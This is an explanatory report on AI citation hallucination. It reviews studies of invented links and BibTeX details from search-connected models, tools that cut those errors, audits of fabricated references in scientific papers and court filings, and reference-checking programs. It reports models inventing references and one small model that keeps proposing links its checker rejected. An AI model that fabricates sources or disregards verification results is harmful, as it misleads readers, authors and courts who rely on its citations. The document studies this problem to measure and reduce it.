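### Links from systems with web search

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web pages exist. Their program requested each page and, if it did not open, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none. Across ten search-connected systems of 2025, the share of links that were hallucinated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research.

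They describe these rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated. A search engine whose index is slightly out of date will return some stale links, which lead to pages that have since disappeared. Four of OpenAI's models gave no stale links, and every dead link they gave was missing from the archive. This suggests that those models were writing some addresses themselves, though the evidence is limited to about 300 to 400 links per model.

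In a larger test with questions from experts in 32 fields, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, because they were either stale or hallucinated. Rao and colleagues then gave these models a link checker to use before finishing their answers. On 435 of the questions, with slightly different rules for classifying links, the share that did not open fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

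A short checking program removed most of the dead links, but the remaining error rate is probably higher than reported. The program could not classify about a fifth of GPT-5.1's links, often because websites block automated visitors. The researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add about two percentage points to the error rate. GPT-5.1 also gave 11 links per question with the checker, compared with 46 in the larger test, so some of the improvement may have come from citing less.

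A link may open but lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without search. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups, and was told to cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge then fetched the sources, including PDFs, and decided whether each reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human raters 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about support.

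The table gives the failure rates on questions about research papers, half of them based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations:

| Model | Wrong reference, no search | Wrong reference, with search | Unsupported claim, no search | Unsupported claim, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search reduced wrong references by about four-fifths for both models. It did less to ensure that the cited sources supported the claims, especially with GPT-5.2. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's answers should not change over time.

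Fan and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between the models. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages, which it could read. If so, some of GPT-5.2's failures came from a limitation of its search tool, and Claude did better partly because it used easier sources.

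### Entries from a bibliographic database

A database can supply the details of a reference that a model would otherwise have to recall or copy. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in April 2026 with BibTeX, a text format many scientists use to store references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and usually the first author of a paper, and asked for its BibTeX entry. All three models could search the web.

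The test set has 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some are highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, some are little-cited papers from 2015 to 2025, and the rest are from 2025 and 2026. For each entry, the researchers scored nine fields, such as title, year and DOI, with six labels:

- Correct: the field matches a published version of the paper.
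- Missing: the model left out a detail that exists.
- Partially correct: the field overlaps with the right answer, as when a title is slightly wrong.
- Substituted: the detail belongs to another paper or the wrong version.
- Fabricated: the detail has no identifiable source.
- Not applicable: the paper has no such detail.

The models got 83.6% of the applicable fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. If the errors had been spread at random, only about 23% of entries would have been entirely correct, so the errors tended to cluster in the same entries. Most errors were omissions, with details missing in 10.1% of fields and fabricated in 1.8%. Accuracy was 92.7% for the highly cited papers, 82.0% for the little-cited ones and 65.0% for the most recent. The author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched. Requiring every surname to match would have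 lowered accuracy on that field from 91% to 80%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then added clibib, a program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publisher's record. They connected it in two ways. In the single-stage design, the model could call clibib while it searched. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote its entry as before, a program fetched the record, and the model revised the entry to match. The table shows the share of fields that were correct:

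| Model | Web search only | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | Not tested | 94.9% |
| All three | 83.6% | Not tested | 91.5% |

The two-stage design raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage design. Rao and Callison-Burch credit the separation of searching from revising for these results.

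However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of that separation. In the two-stage test, the program looked up each paper using the web address or DOI stored in the test set, while in the single-stage test the model had to find the identifier itself. Some of the two-stage advantage must come from starting with the right identifier. A user who knows only a title would not have one, so the 78.3% is a better estimate of how well a model can correct an entry once somebody has identified the paper than of how well the whole system would work for that user.

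Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, made the system find the paper as well. Each of 104 computer-science papers had a deliberately vague description, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Szeider used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout and changed only the harness. In one version the model had ordinary web search. In another it could search DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and wrote the entry itself. In the last, it chose a DBLP record and a program copied the entry straight into a file. The table averages three runs:

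| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes entry | DBLP, program copies entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The model found the right paper 51% of the time with web search and about 83% of the time with DBLP (the sum of the first three rows), whether it wrote the entry itself or the record was copied. Access to the database therefore helped the model find the right paper, and copying the record made the details complete. With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, changing the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad".

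The test favours DBLP, because Szeider drew the papers from it and used its records as the right answers. A system that copies the right DBLP record is perfect by definition, but it would do worse on papers that DBLP does not list. The share of references to the wrong paper hardly changed between the versions, and such references can be otherwise free of errors. Szeider attributes these mistakes to ambiguous descriptions and expects that asking the user to choose between candidates would reduce them.

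### How much credit belongs to the model

Newer models do not always cite better from memory. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser cut-off, it fell from 16.7% to 9.3% between the GPT models and rose from 19.2% to 22.8% between the Claude models. GPT-5-mini also gave less than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, and the real works it named were more highly cited. Some of its improvement may come from naming fewer, better-known works, which helps users who want reliable references but not those who want obscure ones.

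*HalluHard* allows a rough comparison between the gains from a better model and those from a better harness, which varied by task. On the research questions, without search, 87.3% of claims from GPT-5 with reasoning had a wrong reference or no support from the source, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, a difference of 12 percentage points. Adding search lowered the share for GPT-5.2 by about 23 points, to 52.6%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 54 points. On legal questions, the share for the newer GPT model was 13 points lower than for the older one, but adding search raised it slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

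How much a tool helps also depends on the model using it. With the same link checker, GPT-5.1 had 0.6% dead links and the much smaller GPT-5-nano had 7.5%. GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had rejected. A more elaborate search system can also do worse than a simple one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4.8% hallucinated links with ordinary search and 13.3% in its Deep Research version. Rao and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate over many steps of searching and writing, but they could not inspect either system, and Google may have changed more than the number of steps.

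Tools account for most of the improvement in whether references exist and have the right details. In Szeider's test, the link-checking test and *HalluHard*'s research questions, giving the same model tools reduced errors by more than replacing it with its successor usually did. The contribution of newer models is harder to estimate, because those tests cover different tasks and few pairs of successive models. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, for which AA-Omniscience gives only indirect evidence about references.

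The studies cannot separate the effect of the model from that of its search tool on whether sources support the claims they are cited for. OpenAI and Anthropic each supply their own search tool, so Claude's larger gain in *HalluHard* could come from reading sources more carefully, getting better search results or choosing easier pages. Researchers would have to test both models with the same search tool and documents, then repeat the test with another tool.

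## Invented references in published papers and court filings, 2023 to 2026

Tests of language models measure what a model writes before anyone checks it. Authors can then delete bad references, and reviewers, editors or judges may catch those that remain. Several audits have counted the invented references that all of them missed. The number in scientific papers rose steeply from mid-2024, even though newer models and search tools were reducing errors in many tests.

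### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. These are arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from biomedical journals, and the team used a 10% sample of its recent papers. They looked only for references whose titles do not exist:

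1. A program extracted the references from each paper and picked out the titles.
2. It searched for each title in an index built from OpenAlex and a similar database, Semantic Scholar. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that did not look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. After the team cleaned up the titles and searched again, 1.54% remained.
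4. The program looked up the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if there was a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some real references fail all four steps because a program has garbled the title or no database lists the work. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply in 2023. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as ordinary error and count only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

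| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

This method estimates the number of invented references without identifying them. Suppose 1% of references were unmatched before chatbots and 1.4% are now. Of 100,000 new references, 1,400 have no match, about 400 more than at the earlier rate. Each of the 1,400 then has only a 29% chance of being invented, so someone who accused all the authors would usually be wrong. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from a heatwave in a similar way, by comparing total deaths with those in a normal summer, and they often cannot say which deaths the heat caused.

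The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying at its 2022 level. It would be too high if authors had begun to cite more works that the databases lack. But it is probably too low, because a real title with the wrong authors or journal usually passes the check, and so does an invented title that several papers have already copied.

There is also good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much authors had used a model to write. Subfields with more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers on average than the people named in comparable real references, as one would expect if a program had generated likely names.

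In most of the affected papers, invented references made up only a small part of the list. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who spot-checks a few references in a paper from the first group will probably find that they are all real.

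### Audits that identified individual references

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked for invented references in all 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025). A program selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and flagged any whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in the databases. It flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked flagged references by hand and confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 of these papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences.

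Nine out of ten flagged papers had no confirmed invented references, because the program had often misread a title or failed to find a real work. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference had a confirmed invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as invented if they found a similar paper but at least two details, such as the authors and venue, matched no reliable source. Some of their 295 papers may therefore contain corrupted citations rather than fabricated ones.

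A third audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that the team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 contained invented references in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

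These totals are much lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, who estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Even at the peak in early 2026, the *Lancet* audit found about 57 invented references per 10,000 papers. With roughly 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.015% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate was 0.27%, nearly 20 times as high.

The likely reason is the choice of references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. An invented article has no PubMed number unless a person or program has attached another article's number to it, so the excluded references probably contained most of the invented ones. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated how many of its detections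 were correct, but not how many invented references it missed.

The *Lancet* figures are better treated as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figures as an estimate of the full scale. Both show the steepest increase starting in mid-2024. The conference study, which used a third method, found a similar jump between 2024 and 2025, so an error in any one method is unlikely to explain the rise.

### Court filings and official reports

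After *Mata v. Avianca*, judges began to find invented cases in many other filings. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out mere allegations but includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged and not confirmed. The count rose from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

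Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The list covers the United States best because court records there are easier to obtain. It also omits any invented reference that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December. The recent figures may grow as he finds more decisions, and a judge may rule months after the filing. Still, the fall over three quarters is the first sign of improvement in any of these counts. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

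Government reports have contained false references too. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about fake citations in a high-profile US report on children's health, which Trump administration officials played down. They also cite a University of Hong Kong professor who stepped down as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references. They expect invented material to be more common in government and corporate documents than in science, where databases make references easy to check, but they did not measure this.

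### Why inventions increased as models improved

The number of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from models, what share of those are invented, and what share of the invented ones authors miss. Suppose authors take ten times as many references from models, while the share invented falls from 20% to 5%. If authors miss the same share of invented references as before, the number in print will rise to two and a half times its earlier level.

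Greater use of chatbots is therefore enough to explain a rise in invented references, and the link between these references and AI writing supports that explanation. But greater use doesn't fully explain the timing, because researchers quickly took up chatbots for help with writing in early 2023, while invented references rose fastest from mid-2024. Perhaps authors first used chatbots to polish sentences and only later to find sources, but the audits could not show how authors used them.

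Authors may also have used weaker models than those that do best in tests. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this for legal documents by giving 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, then checking more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. False citations here include those that pair the name of one case with the reference number of another, but not those to real cases that fail to support the argument.

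The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% shows that a newer default model can be worse, at least for legal citations. But weaker free models do not explain why invented references in scientific papers began to rise sharply in mid-2024, since the default model did best in this test at that time. The later models also wrote more citations per document than GPT-3.5 and cited less famous cases. A judge can therefore have more work even when the error rate is lower, because obscure cases take longer to check.

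Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that better models would not solve the problem in courts. The fall in Charlotin's numbers is some evidence against this, although lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished. Not everyone who files in court uses a free model.

There is stronger evidence that many authors did not check their references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing invented references with others from the same field and time. Before 2023, the affected papers' last authors had published 62% less than those in the comparison group on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Less experienced researchers know fewer of the real works in a field, so they are less likely to notice a false title, and a sole author has no colleague to notice it. By 2025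 these last authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so their mistakes had more chances to reach print.

Some authors may have copied an invented reference without using a model. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent 2024 conference paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", which more than one paper had cited. Databases create such entries from other papers' reference lists. Someone who checks only that a title appears in Google Scholar could wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

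Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research agents also contributed to the rise from mid-2024 by supplying citations automatically. The dates only weakly support this. Bing Chat and Perplexity had been available since early 2023, and paying ChatGPT users could browse the web that year, well before the steep rise. ChatGPT's dedicated search feature launched in late 2024, after the rise had begun. Growing use of the earlier tools could still have contributed.

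The tests also give little reason to blame search itself. In *HalluHard*, search cut wrong references by about four-fifths. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, checked 100 references from dedicated academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. He found that these tools almost never invented a reference, because they retrieve real papers and use code to check each citation. General chatbots with search are less reliable and still made up some links in tests from 2025. They could also have contributed indirectly, by leading authors to trust every reference more, including those the model wrote from memory, but nobody has measured this effect.

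The best-supported explanation is that more authors took references from models and many did not look them up. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require records of which tool each author used, whether search was on, and what the author checked.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones by their calculation. The moderators were evidently rejecting many of these papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references passed.

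The failure is less serious than that figure suggests. If the 4.5-fold difference held throughout, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Most invented references got through because arXiv accepts most papers and the invented references are spread thinly among them. To stop them, moderators would have to check each paper's references.

Journal review removed few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The true share could be somewhat lower, since some unmatched references are real and a journal would have no reason to delete them. Invented references were most common in the lowest-ranked tenth of biomedical journals and least common in the highest-ranked tenth.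 Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. According to Topaz, other papers were already citing some of the invented references, which also appeared in systematic reviews that inform medical care. Topaz's team wants publishers to check references in papers at submission and to screen those already published.

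arXiv responded in May 2026 with penalties. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that authors are responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, such as an invented reference or a comment the model left in the text, arXiv can ban them for a year. After that, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it will take their papers only once another outlet has accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and also accepts complaints from readers.

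Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) describes research-integrity experts who welcome the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. The audits support that doubt. Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references, and most papers with a single flagged reference contain none, so someone has to check each case by hand before imposing a ban.

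Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from a database. Under arXiv's rule, that author would still be responsible for not opening the source. Sakai and colleagues would rather give authors a program to check their references before submission. The two approaches could work together, since authors would have both a reason to check and a quick way to do it. None of the audits covers the months since arXiv's rule began, so its effect is unknown.

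### Programs that check references

A checking program can fail by missing bad references or by flagging good ones. Its recall is the share of bad references it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged references that are bad.

*CiteAudit* presents a checker and compares it with other systems on two sets of references. The first set contains 2,500 references with deliberately introduced errors and 3,586 correct ones. The second comes from real manuscripts and contains 467 references with naturally occurring errors and 2,889 without. The checker reads each reference from the PDF, looks for it in a store of verified works, searches the web and, if necessary, consults scholarly databases. A model then compares the details and labels the reference "fake" if it finds any serious mismatch, even if the work exists.

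| System | Precision, introduced errors | Recall, introduced errors | Precision, real manuscripts | Recall, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s checker | 94.7% | 97.1% | 74.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 91.4% | 21.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.6% | 75.2% | 46.0% | 75.2% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 74.4% | 72.4% | 19.9% | 72.4% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the correct references in the first set but nearly half of those from real manuscripts. The first set came from clean official records, while authors abbreviate journal names and leave out details. The researchers describe the results on the two sets as consistent, which is hard to accept for GPT-5.2, because a developer who tested it only on the first set would badly underestimate the false alarms. They also found that general chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

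Bad references were also far more common in this test than they are in print. The *CiteAudit* checker wrongly flagged 5.2% of the correct references from real manuscripts. Suppose a publisher runs it on 10,000 references, of which 40 are invented and the rest correct. It would catch about 38 of the 40 but also flag about 514 correct ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. This would still help an editor, who would have to look at 552 references instead of 10,000, but it would be a poor basis for automatic rejection. A later system, described in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), has a separate category for references it cannot settle.

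Lawyers can look up a case for free on CourtListener, a database of US court records run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Its service for developers can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million case citations. Hicks points out that the lookup confirms only that a case exists.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether AI agents could do more of this work. Their test, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short legal texts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, which models wrote for an earlier study. Most of these statements are wrong. The test includes five kinds of error: a case that does not exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a false account of what the court decided.

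GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with a legal database, web search and up to 30 steps per text, compared with 58.2% without the tools. But its precision with the tools was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. A clerk might prefer GPT-5 if missing as few errors as possible matters most, or Claude Code if there is little time to follow up flags.

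GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false accounts of a decision. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers that Westlaw and LexisNexis have. Missing records also caused false alarms. CourtListener had no match for 132 of the correct citations, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as false. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged two-thirds of them.

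These results may not carry over to real filings. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in a careful brief. The texts are also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000. But the agents also found over ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as a volume number given as 216 instead of 276.
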